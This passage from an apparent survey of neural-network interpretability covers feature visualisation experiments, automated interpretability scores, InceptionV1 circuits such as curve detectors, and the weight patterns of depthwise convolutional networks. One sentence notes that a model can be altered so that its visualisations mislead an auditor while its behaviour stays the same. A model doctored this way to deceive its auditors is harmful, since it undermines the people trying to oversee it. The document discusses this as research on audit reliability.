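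The tests covered features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four general-purpose models of the same size class scored between 71 and 80, and they also did worse on the descriptions. One of these, DINOv2, had the lowest clicking score, although people felt more confident in their descriptions of its features than in those of any other model. Feeling confident is therefore weak evidence that a viewer has understood a feature.

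Neither classification accuracy nor accuracy at outlining objects correlated significantly with these scores. The best predictor was whether a model's features respond in small regions of an image. However, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no reliable link in the 2023 data between how concentrated a unit's activations were and how well people understood it. They compared individual units within networks, whereas Colin and colleagues compared averages for only six models, so the newer result needs testing on more models.

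Every participant in these experiments saw an image made with MACO, nine photographs and heatmaps of the activation all at once, so the experiments don't isolate the contribution of optimised images. The results therefore change the comparison between networks, but not the one between optimised images and photographs.

### Scoring units without people

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people. For each of the two photographs, the program computes the average similarity to the exciting references and subtracts the average similarity to the low-response references. If d⁺ is the result for the exciting photograph and d⁻ the result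 for the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α(d⁺ − d⁻))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how strongly the difference counts. For example, p is 0.88 when d⁺ = 0.3, d⁻ = −0.1 and α = 5. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The score predicted human accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.80 over individual units and 0.98 over whole networks. Random variation in the human answers limits the correlation over units to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to pick the easiest and hardest units from InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50 before anyone had judged them, and new participants confirmed the predictions. These figures apply to dataset examples, but with optimised images as references, the correlation over networks was still 0.95.

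The program can also succeed by elimination. d⁺ is 0 if the exciting photograph resembles both sets of references equally, and d⁻ could be −0.4 if the other photograph closely resembles the low-response set. The probability is then 0.88 again, although the exciting references did not help. An automated score that follows the human test this closely probably has the same uneven baseline.

With that reservation, the score makes it possible to compare far more units than human tests could. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used dataset examples to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 was the most interpretable by this measure, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. They also trained a ResNet-50 and scored it after every pass through the training images. The score rose sharply during the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept rising. The researchers suggest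 that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones.

Within a network, the average score falls over roughly the first fifth of the layers, rises for most of the remaining depth and drops again near the end. So deep units are not generally harder to understand than early ones when people can see what excites them, even though their filters are unreadable when printed. The human data from 2023 showed no clear relation between score and depth in most networks, but they covered fewer than a hundred units in a typical network, so a pattern this small could easily have gone undetected.

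*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents automated measures of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and whether they contain several distinct themes. The measures compare the examples' meanings, as represented by another model, instead of simulating a choice between two photographs. The paper's user studies compare the measures with human judgements.

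### Comparing activations layer by layer

People's predictions are an indirect test, because they depend on the viewer as well as the image. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a test that needs no viewer in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). If an optimised image for the class "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

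They made an optimised image for each class in InceptionV1's last layer, where they already knew what every unit should detect. They then fed the images back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. They measured similarity with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations, so the optimised images' unusually strong activations don't lower the result by themselves.

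To make layers comparable, similarities are rescaled so that the average is 0 for photographs of different classes and 1 for photographs of the same class. Suppose that in some layer, the average correlation is 0.5 between pairs of cat photographs, 0.3 between cat and airplane photographs, and 0.35 between cat photographs and the optimised cat image. The normalised similarity of the optimised image is then (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

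Through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the result was close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat was about as dissimilar to the optimised image of a cat as to photographs of other classes. The similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but the mismatch extends into layers whose units respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

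This is strong evidence that the network arrives at "cat" differently for the optimised image than for photographs. But an optimised image with a value of 0 could still share some cat features with photographs of cats. A value of 0 represents the similarity between photographs of a cat and an airplane, which comes partly from their natural lighting, textures and backgrounds. An optimised image lacks much of this, so its cat features might raise its similarity no higher than the airplane's.

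The main check also covers only one network, only images for whole classes and only the 2017 method. An image for a unit halfway up the network passes through fewer layers and might do better or worse. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method should run the same check, although passing it would not prove that the images are reliable.

An image far from ordinary input can still carry information about the system it excites. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle (2025) built a model that predicts human brain activity from the activations of an image network, and optimised images to excite chosen brain regions. Shinkle then showed the images to people in a brain scanner and reports that this validated the method. This test is stricter than that of Bladon and Bent, who relied on a model's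 own predictions for their optimised faces.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

The sharp fall in accuracy for less extreme photographs has a mathematical counterpart. Optimisation can find the image that activates a unit most and the image that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues prove that these two images and their activations do not determine how the unit responds to any other image.

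Suppose two units have activations between 0 and 1, and the same images produce the highest and lowest activations in both. For one photograph of a cat, the first unit gives 0.99 and the second gives 0.01. A viewer who knows only the extreme images has to make the same prediction for both units. Predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.49 for each, and moving the prediction towards one unit's activation increases the error for the other.

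By the theorem, such a pair is always possible. Whatever rule a viewer uses to predict a unit's responses from its two extremes, some unit with those extremes will differ from the prediction by at least half its range on some image. Always predicting the middle of the range is never wrong by more than half the range. Without further knowledge, the optimised images therefore can't guarantee a smaller maximum error than a prediction that ignores them.

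Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much a viewer would have to know about the unit in advance. The table gives their answers.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can predict its value, exactly or approximately | Can tell whether it is nearer its highest or lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
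| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The exceptions are straight lines, which are fixed by their two endpoints, constant functions, which have the same value everywhere, and functions with a known limit on their rate of change. With such a limit, images close to the highest point must have similar activations. For example, if the highest activation is 1 and the activation can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, an image 3 units away must have an activation of at least 0.7. None of these exceptions describes a deep unit in an ordinary network. A ReLU unit is only piecewise linear, so its values at two endpoints do not fix the values between them.

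The negative answer for linear functions with several inputs is compatible with the argument that a first-layer filter's best input is a copy of the filter, because the negative answer applies when each pixel's value is limited to a fixed range. For example, suppose two units compute 0.9x + 0.1y and 0.1x + 0.9y, where x and y are pixel values between 0 and 1. Both units are highest at (1, 1) and lowest at (0, 0), but for the image (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1. The optimised image is therefore the same for both units and shows only that their weights are positive.

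The difference arises because the theorem limits each pixel separately, whereas the argument for the first layer limits the length of the whole patch. With a fixed length, the best images for the first and second units are proportional to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) respectively, so the weights are visible again. This works because the units are linear. A different limit would not help for a deep unit, because the ReLUs still allow it to behave in many ways between its extremes.

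The theorem concerns only what can be guaranteed, and real units may behave better than its worst case. Training on photographs may well produce units whose strongest responses are a fair guide to their weaker ones. The human results suggest that this is true only up to a point, since optimised images helped people with the photographs that excited a unit most but barely helped with those at the 99th percentile of activation. Dataset examples have the same limitation in principle, because nine photographs show a unit's activation only for those nine.

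### How far to rely on optimised images

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its optimised images mislead, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. This matters most to an auditor checking a model that someone else supplied. For unaltered networks, the layer-by-layer check and the human experiments are more relevant.

Optimised images can still be useful despite these results, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. In the first human experiment, people did far better with optimised images than with no reference images. Optimised images can also correct a misreading of photographs, as with the unit that responded to flowers as well as dogs' faces. A single case like this can show that a description is incomplete, even if the images give no advantage on average.

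Newer methods may do better, but their developers have often measured something other than how well people can predict a unit's activation from the images. Görgün and colleagues, for example, found in a user study that people could understand VITAL's images more easily than those of earlier methods. But an image may be easy to understand simply because it resembles a photograph, even if it doesn't help people predict the unit's activation.

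The usual advice is to look at optimised images and dataset examples together. Olah and colleagues recommended this from the start. Geirhos and colleagues give the same advice and add that optimised images are suitable for forming a hypothesis about a unit but not for confirming one. The evidence for combining the two is mixed. In the test with covered photographs, five dataset examples and four optimised images together gave no better results than nine of either kind.

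But results for individual units can differ greatly from the average. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, only four of the ten participants were right about one unit with optimised images, while nine were right with photographs. For another unit, the numbers were reversed. It makes sense to look at both kinds of reference, because nobody could have known in advance which would fail.

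## Reading hidden-layer weights in context: InceptionV1

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI published a series of articles on how units in InceptionV1 are built from units in earlier layers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the opening article, argue that anyone who knows what two units detect can make sense of the weights between them. They call a set of features, together with the weights that link them, a "circuit". Voss and colleagues collect the methods for reading those weights in *Visualizing Weights*. Each method deals with at least one of the three barriers they name: missing context, indirect interactions, and the sheer number of weights.

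### Compressing a filter into three colours

The simplest method needs no knowledge of what the channels represent. A filter's weights fill a table W with one row per position and one column per input channel, so a 5×5 filter with 100 input channels has a table of 25 rows and 100 columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

W ≈ S C

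Each of the three rows of C describes a group of channels and how much each one counts in it. Each of the three columns of S gives the strength of one group at every position. Voss and colleagues use a one-sided version, in which the numbers in C can't be negative but those in S can. The three columns of S become the red, green and blue values of a small colour picture.

For example, suppose a filter has two positions and four input channels, with weights of (2, 1, −2, −1) on the left and (−2, −1, 2, 1) on the right. NMF with two groups puts channels 1 and 2 in one group and channels 3 and 4 in the other. The first group has a strength of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the second group has the reverse. If C could contain negative numbers, a single group of (2, 1, −2, −1) would fit the weights just as well, but it would combine channels with opposite effects.

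The method produces smooth, orderly shapes when applied to filters in mixed4d, a layer in the later half of InceptionV1. Voss and colleagues suggest it as a quick check that a unit has learned something. The colours have no fixed meaning, because red only marks whichever group the program lists first. The groups are less suited to closer study, because one group can mix channels that detect quite different things, and the network applies its ReLUs to single channels, not groups. Each filter also has its own groups, so the results are hard to combine into an account of a whole layer.

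### Stripes in the last layers

Some patterns in these pictures are informative even without labels. In InceptionV1's last convolutional layers, the filters all show horizontal stripes. *Weight Banding* (2021) reports similar stripes in ResNet50 and VGG19. The stripes look so uniform that the researchers first suspected a bug.

A striped filter has nearly the same weights all the way across each row, so it distinguishes above from below but not left from right. The researchers hypothesise that the stripes preserve information that a later step would destroy. InceptionV1 ends with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid of activations with its average. The final classifier therefore receives the amount of each feature in the image but not its location. If one channel detects sky and another detects grass, their averages are the same whether the sky is above the grass or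 below it. A striped filter with positive weights for sky in its top row and for grass in its bottom row responds most strongly where sky is above grass, so its average retains some information about their arrangement.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a simplified network that reliably developed stripes. Rotating all the training images by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, so they must reflect something about photographs and not a numerical fault. Removing the global average pooling eliminated the stripes, although the fully connected layer then needed 49 times as many weights and the network overfitted. When the researchers averaged only along each row, which preserves vertical position, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but appeared clearly in the layer before it. They had not expected this, and the hypothesis does not obviously explain it.

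They then retrained three standard networks. Rotating the images turned the stripes in all of them, but removing the pooling eliminated the stripes only in InceptionV1 and ResNet50. VGG19 doesn't fit the hypothesis well anyway, because its standard design ends in ordinary max pooling, which leaves 49 positions for the fully connected layers to treat separately. AlexNet also has max pooling before its fully connected layers, but has no stripes. Global average pooling is therefore probably one cause of the stripes but not the only one.

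### Labelling the units at both ends

Voss and colleagues supply the missing context by using feature visualisations as labels. They print only the kernel slices with the largest weights, each beside two optimised images, one for the unit that supplies the input and one for the unit that receives it. They compare a network to a compiled program, with these images as the variable names.

Labelled slices show which features a unit responds to and where. For example, Olah and colleagues found a car detector in layer mixed4c with positive weights for window detectors at the top and wheel detectors at the bottom.

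The filter can also be divided by position instead of by channel. The weights at one position p form a list w_p, with one number for each channel. Activation maximisation can then search for the image x with the largest value of

w_p · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of activations in the layer below at a single position. Doing this for every position of a car detector gives a grid of small images, with windows above wheels. This is the closest equivalent of a first-layer print for a deep filter. It also copes better with negative weights than a print does. The search runs through the real network, so it can only lower an unwanted activation to zero, and never below. But a single image per position can't do justice to a unit that accepts several different things in the same place.

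Feature visualisation can also label the groups found by NMF. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) applies it to the fifteen units in layer mixed3a that respond where fine texture meets coarse texture. The strongest weights of all fifteen units connect to the same two groups of input channels. The optimised image for one group shows fine texture, and the one for the other shows coarse texture. Tests with artificial patterns of varying fineness confirmed both labels.

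A unit that detects fine texture on the left has positive weights for the fine group on the left and negative ones on the right, while its weights for the coarse group have the opposite signs. Other units have the same arrangement, rotated. Two labels and an angle therefore describe most of the large weights. Some weights do not fit this description. For example, one input channel detects contrasts between textures and already has its own direction, but the unit that receives it seems to respond to it as just another sign of fine texture. NMF found similar pairs of groups in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, so the arrangement is not unique to InceptionV1.

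### Multiplying weights to skip layers

InceptionV1 contains narrow sublayers whose channels are often hard to label. Before many of its 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels so that the larger convolution needs less computation. With so few channels, each one often carries several unrelated features, so no single label fits it. Units in the wider layer before the 1×1 convolution are usually easier to label.

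Voss and colleagues therefore skip the narrow layer by multiplying the weights on either side of it. The results are called expanded weights:

E(p, j) = Σₘ W(p, m) V(m, j)

V(m, j) is the weight from channel j of the wide layer to channel m of the narrow one, and W(p, m) is the unit's weight for channel m at position p. Suppose channel j has weights of 2 and 1 to two narrow channels, and the unit's weights for those channels are 3 and −4. The expanded weight is (3 × 2) + (−4 × 1) = 2. In practice, the researchers compute the gradient of the unit while ignoring each non-linear step or replacing it with the closest linear one, so they don't need to know how the software stores the weights.

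The multiplication leaves out the ReLU in the narrow layer, so the expanded weight of 2 is correct only when both narrow channels are active. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their published combined weights also ignore one ReLU, but they still find them useful.

Expanded weights can also simplify a circuit whose individual steps look complicated. Unit 208 in mixed3b responds to black-and-white areas at the centre of its receptive field. Its strongest inputs are five units that each distinguish black-and-white from colour differently. Expanding the weights back one more layer shows that these inputs together cause colour at the centre to inhibit the unit.

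The method fails for unit 345 in the same layer, one of the boundary detectors for which the effects of fine texture cancel out. Its direct weights still correctly show that high-low frequency detectors facing either way excite it.

Voss and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as computing the gradient for a particular image, finding the largest gradient that any image can produce, or collecting gradients from many images and sorting them into typical cases. They leave the details to later work. Suppose extra fine texture on the left raises the unit's activation by 1 when the left side is already finer, and lowers it by 1 otherwise. The two effects add up to zero, but the gradient for either kind of image shows a strong effect. All of these remedies depend on images, so they lose part of the appeal of reading fixed weights.

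Expanded weights that span several layers often form smooth shapes that look like electron orbital diagrams. Voss and colleagues do not know how to interpret these shapes.

### The curve detectors

The most thorough study in the series examines ten units in mixed3b that detect curves at different orientations. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, began by establishing what the units respond to. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated unit 379, one of the ten. The images that activated it strongly were reliably curves at the right orientation. Weak activations were far more common and often came from images in which Cammarata had seen no curve. Weighted by the size of the activation, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

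Drawings of simple curves gave clearer results, raising the units' activations by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. As the researchers rotated a curve, one unit's activation faded while the next one's grew. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" is much safer than a label taken from optimised images alone because it is based on weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest.

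The main inputs to these units are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a, the layer before. Olah and colleagues describe the weights for the simpler curve detectors. In a mixed3b unit that responds to arches (∩), the 5×5 slice for the simpler arch detector contains positive weights that form an arch, with small negative weights or zeros around them. At each point along the large curve, the unit responds to a small curve that runs along it. In the slice for a simpler detector of the opposite curve (∪), the weights along the arch are negative. If the simpler detector's orientation differs slightly from the unit's, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arch that the detector matches better.

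Suppose the arch covers five cells, with weights of 1 for the early ∩ detector and −1 for the early ∪ detector in each cell. An arch in the image that activates the ∩ detector by 1 in all five cells gives a total of 5. A curly texture that activates both detectors by 1 in every cell gives 5 − 5 = 0. Because of the negative weights, the unit responds to the arch but not to the texture, even though the texture contains just as many small arches.

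The other curve detectors have the same arrangement of weights, rotated to match their own orientations, so a reader who understands one unit largely understands all ten. The repetition is also evidence that the pattern is real, because the same arrangement is unlikely to appear ten times at the appropriate angles by chance.

For a stronger test, Olah wrote the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following the group's account of the algorithm rather than copying the trained values. In this network of about 50,000 weights, edge filters feed line detectors, which feed early curve detectors, which feed the final ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the handwritten network's units and InceptionV1's had approximately the same activations on drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations.

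A mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have produced working curve detectors, so the handmade detectors' success is good evidence that the researchers had identified a workable method and that the large weights implement something like it. But drawn curves are an easy test, and the handmade detectors lacked the trained ones' tolerance for different colours and textures. The trained network may well get that tolerance from weights that the account leaves out.

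### How far the reading can be trusted

Interpreting a hidden weight depends on labels for the units it connects, and those labels come from evidence other than the weight. The curve detectors had unusually good labels, but the labels for most other units in the series were based only on an optimised image and some photographs. Such labels predict a unit's strongest responses much better than its ordinary ones. Inspecting the weights also doesn't reveal a wrong label, because the car detector's weights would look the same if the supposed wheel detector also responded to clocks.

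The weights can still provide a partial check on a unit's label. If a unit seems to detect curves, its inputs should detect parts of curves in suitable places, and later units that use it should detect things with curves in them. Olah and colleagues found both. This evidence does not depend on the curve detector's own activations, so it adds to the evidence from the photographs and drawings.

Examining only the largest weights is another weakness. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation in the curve detectors' weights, but they say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. The handmade network shows that a detector can work on simple drawings without copying these smaller weights, but nobody measured how much they matter for photographs.

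Curve detectors are also relatively easy to study. They lie only a few layers from the image, they come in rotated copies, and a researcher can draw as many test images as necessary. Even so, Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand them in a week and then spent months on them. They argue that the basic function of a family of units is usually clear at a glance, and that only a complete account takes so long.

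The evidence is thinner for objects. *Zoom In* describes a circuit over four layers with separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later units combine them and respond to a head facing either way. The weights also favour images in which the head is on the correct side of the neck. The account is detailed and plausible, but the researchers had not yet tested it by editing the weights. Many units in the deeper layers also respond to several unrelated things, which makes their connections hard to interpret one by one.

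### Replacing the units and automating the search

The ten curve detector units leave gaps at some orientations, which Cammarata and colleagues attributed partly to "double curve" units that respond to curves in two directions. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found features that detect curves at several of the missing orientations. Each of these features is a combination of units, so it can't be found by examining units one at a time. One double curve unit split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both directions. This third feature weakened when Gorton increased the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, which suggests that it was partly a product of the method. Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey.

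Researchers can also trace circuits in later layers by using features instead of units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) traces features for animals facing left and right to later features for white fluffy dogs and dogs' legs. One of its methods removes a feature's activity and identifies the feature in the next layer that changes most, rather than reading the weights.

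Hamblin and colleagues automated the choice of weights in 2022, according to *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024). Their program starts from one unit, scores the kernel slices in the layers before it, and keeps only the most important slices, up to a chosen number, so that the reduced network still approximates the unit's activations. Varying this number could show how much the small weights contribute, which the InceptionV1 researchers could not say.

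*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes manual analysis of weights as impractical for large models. An earlier, partly automated method uses a few example images of a concept to find a single circuit for whatever the images have in common. The 2025 method instead looks for separate circuits for finer concepts.

By 2026, much of this work concerned vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, again with orientations that together cover the full circle. These detectors are features from a sparse autoencoder, and the links between features come from gradients for particular images rather than from fixed weights. To test a circuit, the researchers held everything outside it at typical values and measured how much of the score for the correct class remained. Averaged over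 circuits of different sizes, 94% remained for circuits made of features and 61% for circuits made of units. Finding a circuit takes the program a few seconds per image, but the researchers had to annotate 6,600 features by hand to learn what the circuits contain.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested whether large fixed weights are the important ones. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates part of a vision transformer using sparse features. Its weights link features in different layers, so one can read the links without running any images. But some of the largest weights joined features that were rarely active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the proportion of cases in which both features were active. A weight of 5 between features that are both active in 0.1% of cases then becomes 0.005, while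 a weight of 1 between features that are both active in 10% of cases becomes 0.1.

For each of 50 ImageNet classes, researchers used different measures to choose the ten most important earlier features, then fixed these features at their average activation. The better the measure, the more the model's accuracy should fall.

| Features chosen by | CLIP | DINO | Transformer trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
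| None fixed | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random choice | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Weight alone | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Coincidence alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Weight × coincidence | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The combined measure found the most important features in all three models. Small differences in the table mean little, since even fixing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by six points, but the gap between 48% and 22% is large. These weights belong to a network trained to imitate the model, not to the model itself. Still, the result suggests caution in selecting the largest weights in InceptionV1, because a large weight has no effect when its input channel is inactive.

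Language models can now read raw weights as text, so the task is less limited by human patience. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and name the game it had learned to play. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) points out that the prompt stated what each input channel represented and that the first-layer weights corresponded directly to places on the game's grid. GPT-6 Astra therefore had the same advantages as a person looking at AlexNet's first layer.

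Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small convolutional image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters. The prompts identified the input channels as red, green and blue but did not name the classes, and Claude could not use tools or run the networks. By its own account, it examined the first and last layers closely and only sampled the ones between. In a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57% accurate, it correctly found that a deep feature it described as dark green favoured output 4. It concluded that output 4 meant "frog", but the class was trees.

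Ahmed also changed the order of the outputs in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are vehicles and animals. The model found which four outputs belonged together, but it named the classes in the dataset's usual order, so all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. It had evidently grouped the outputs using the weights but named them from memory.

Most of these results come from single runs. Ahmed also notes that tracing so many weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. A model with access to code could calculate expanded weights, run the network on images and label the hidden units before interpreting the connections. Ahmed proposes a further experiment that gives the model Python, to test whether the difficulty is in the arithmetic or in understanding the weights.

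## Depthwise networks, whose deep filters still look orderly

Researchers had to label units, multiply layers together or compress the weights to find order in InceptionV1's deep filters. In some later networks that use depthwise convolutions, including MobileNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, the order is visible in the printed slices of deep kernels. These networks look like a counterexample to the rule that printed filters stop being informative after the first layer.

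### One kernel slice per channel

An ordinary convolutional layer compares neighbouring positions and mixes channels in a single step. Let Xⱼ be input channel j, and let ∗ stand for sliding a kernel slice over a channel. Leaving out the bias and the ReLU, output channel i is

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ∗ Xⱼ

Every pair of input and output channels has its own slice Kᵢⱼ. A layer with C input and C output channels and k×k slices therefore has C² slices and k²C² weights.

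A depthwise-separable layer splits the work into two steps. The depthwise convolution applies one slice Kⱼ to each channel and keeps the channels apart. The pointwise convolution, which is a 1×1 convolution, then adds up the results at each position with a weight for each channel:

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ)

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) gives the number of weights in a depthwise separable layer as k²C + C², for k×k filters and C channels. ConvNeXt Tiny's last layers have 7×7 depthwise filters and 768 channels. With those dimensions, an ordinary convolutional layer would have 28.9 million weights, while a depthwise separable one has 627,456, of which 94% are pointwise. The pointwise share in ConvNeXt is actually higher, because each block has two pointwise convolutions with extra channels between them.

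The two formulas agree if Kᵢⱼ = WᵢⱼKⱼ. A depthwise-separable layer is therefore an ordinary layer in which all units must use the same spatial pattern on a given channel and can differ only in the size and sign of the weight they give it. Without this constraint, 768 units could use 768 different patterns on the same channel.

Depthwise layers also have far fewer slices to look at. ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, a later version of the network, has 6,624 depthwise slices in its 18 depthwise layers. At one second per slice, a reader could look through all of them in under two hours, compared with 73 hours for one late layer of VGG-16.

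*Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) describes networks from ResNet to ConvNeXt as increasingly restricting the spatial step and compensating with channel mixing and depth. The slices themselves, however, became larger again. Enlarging ConvNeXt's depthwise kernels from 3×3 to 7×7 improved its accuracy, but 9×9 and 11×11 kernels added little more.

### Patterns at every depth

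Babaiee and colleagues, who saw no structure in the slices of ordinary networks, found clear and recurring patterns in depthwise ones. To sort them, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The procedure had four steps:

1. Subtract the average from each kernel's weights and rescale the kernel to length 1, so that only its shape matters.
2. Train the autoencoder to compress each kernel into a single number between 0 and 1 and to rebuild the kernel from that number. The researchers did this separately for 5×5 and 7×7 kernels, with over a million of each.
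3. Feed evenly spaced numbers into the rebuilding half, which produces a continuous series of patterns, and name the most prominent stretches by eye.
4. Assign each kernel to the most similar pattern, provided that the match is close enough.

The most common patterns resemble a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell shape minus a broader one. They have a bright centre in a dark surround, or the reverse. The bright-centred version responds where a channel's activation is higher at one point than around it. Other kernels resemble the first derivative of this shape, with one bright side and one dark side, and respond where the activation rises in a particular direction. Second derivatives, which respond to bars, are rarer. Some kernels look like crosses, whose origin the researchers could not explain.

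A 7×7 kernel counted as matching a pattern if their cosine dissimilarity was below 0.3, meaning a correlation above 0.7. At that threshold, the pattern accounts for only about half of the variation among the kernel's weights, so a matching kernel can still be quite noisy. But the standard is demanding, since a random 7×7 kernel would typically have a correlation of around 0.14, positive or negative, with any one pattern.

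| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Kernels classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 83.0% | 97% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 86.3% | 82% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8% | 81% |
| MogaNet Small | 83.4% | 79% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 57% |

Babaiee and colleagues report that more accurate networks generally have more classifiable kernels. The table supports this only loosely, since the most accurate network in it ranks third for classifiable kernels. A network's design seems to matter more than its accuracy.

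In ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, the patterns appear in every depthwise layer, but their proportions change with depth. Differences of Gaussians dominate the early layers, and crosses make up almost all of the recognisable kernels in the last layer. Other networks have exceptions, such as one late layer of HorNet Tiny that contains few or no recognisable kernels, although the neighbouring layers look normal.

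Kernel size alone does not explain the order. A 7×7 kernel has more room for a visible pattern than VGG's 3×3 slices, but the researchers also found centred and one-sided patterns in MobileNetV3's 3×3 depthwise kernels. They had to cluster these with a different method because the autoencoder worked poorly on such small kernels.

Kernels that match none of the patterns may still have structure. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) had already measured how the weights at different positions vary together across a layer's depthwise kernels. Neighbouring weights tended to rise and fall together, and the variation was concentrated at the centre in early layers and more spread out in later ones. Random kernels with the same covariances were a better starting point for training than the usual random weights, even when the covariances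 came from a smaller network. Most of these experiments used ConvMixer, the network with the fewest classifiable kernels in the table.

### Eight patterns in place of thousands of kernels

A kernel can look like a simple pattern and still depend on small deviations from it. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, tested this by replacing every depthwise kernel of a trained network with a scaled and shifted copy of one of a few patterns. For each trained kernel y, they chose the pattern x and the numbers a and b that brought ax + b closest to y. For example, if a row of the pattern is (−1, 2, −1) and the same row of the trained kernel is (0.1, 0.7, 0.1), then a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 give an exact copy of that row, because −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

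They began with 50 patterns from an autoencoder and repeatedly removed the one whose removal harmed ConvNeXtV2 Tiny's performance least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. They then added close variants of those ten, searched again and ended with eight. The table shows the results of replacing the kernels while leaving all other weights unchanged.

| Network | Depthwise kernels | Original accuracy | Eight chosen patterns | Eight random patterns |
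|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3% | 73.1% | 0.11% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 0.96% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. The random patterns also had the best available a and b for each kernel, so fitting these values does not explain why the chosen patterns succeeded. The number of patterns does not explain it either, since ten patterns evenly spaced along the autoencoder's range left ConvNeXtV2 Tiny with 1.0% accuracy.

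This is strong evidence that the trained kernels are close to the eight patterns in ways that affect the network's accuracy, because the pointwise weights were trained with the original kernels and were not adjusted for the new ones. The search used ConvNeXtV2 Tiny's own accuracy, which could have inflated that network's result, but the patterns worked about equally well in HorNet. ConvNeXtV2 Tiny's error rate still rose considerably, from 17.0% to 23.3%, so the details that the patterns leave out contribute to its accuracy.

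Lindeberg and colleagues described the eight patterns with formulas from scale-space theory, which studies images at different degrees of blur. Four patterns blur slightly and take the difference between the activation at one position and its neighbour to the left, right, above or below. Two others compare the left side with the right, or the top with the bottom, over a somewhat wider area. One sharpens, and the last is a small Gaussian blob. When they replaced the eight patterns with the formulas, again without retraining, ConvNeXtV2 Tiny's accuracy was 65.7% at best. The formulas capture the general shapes well, but leaving out the remaining irregularities lowered accuracy by another 11 percentage points.

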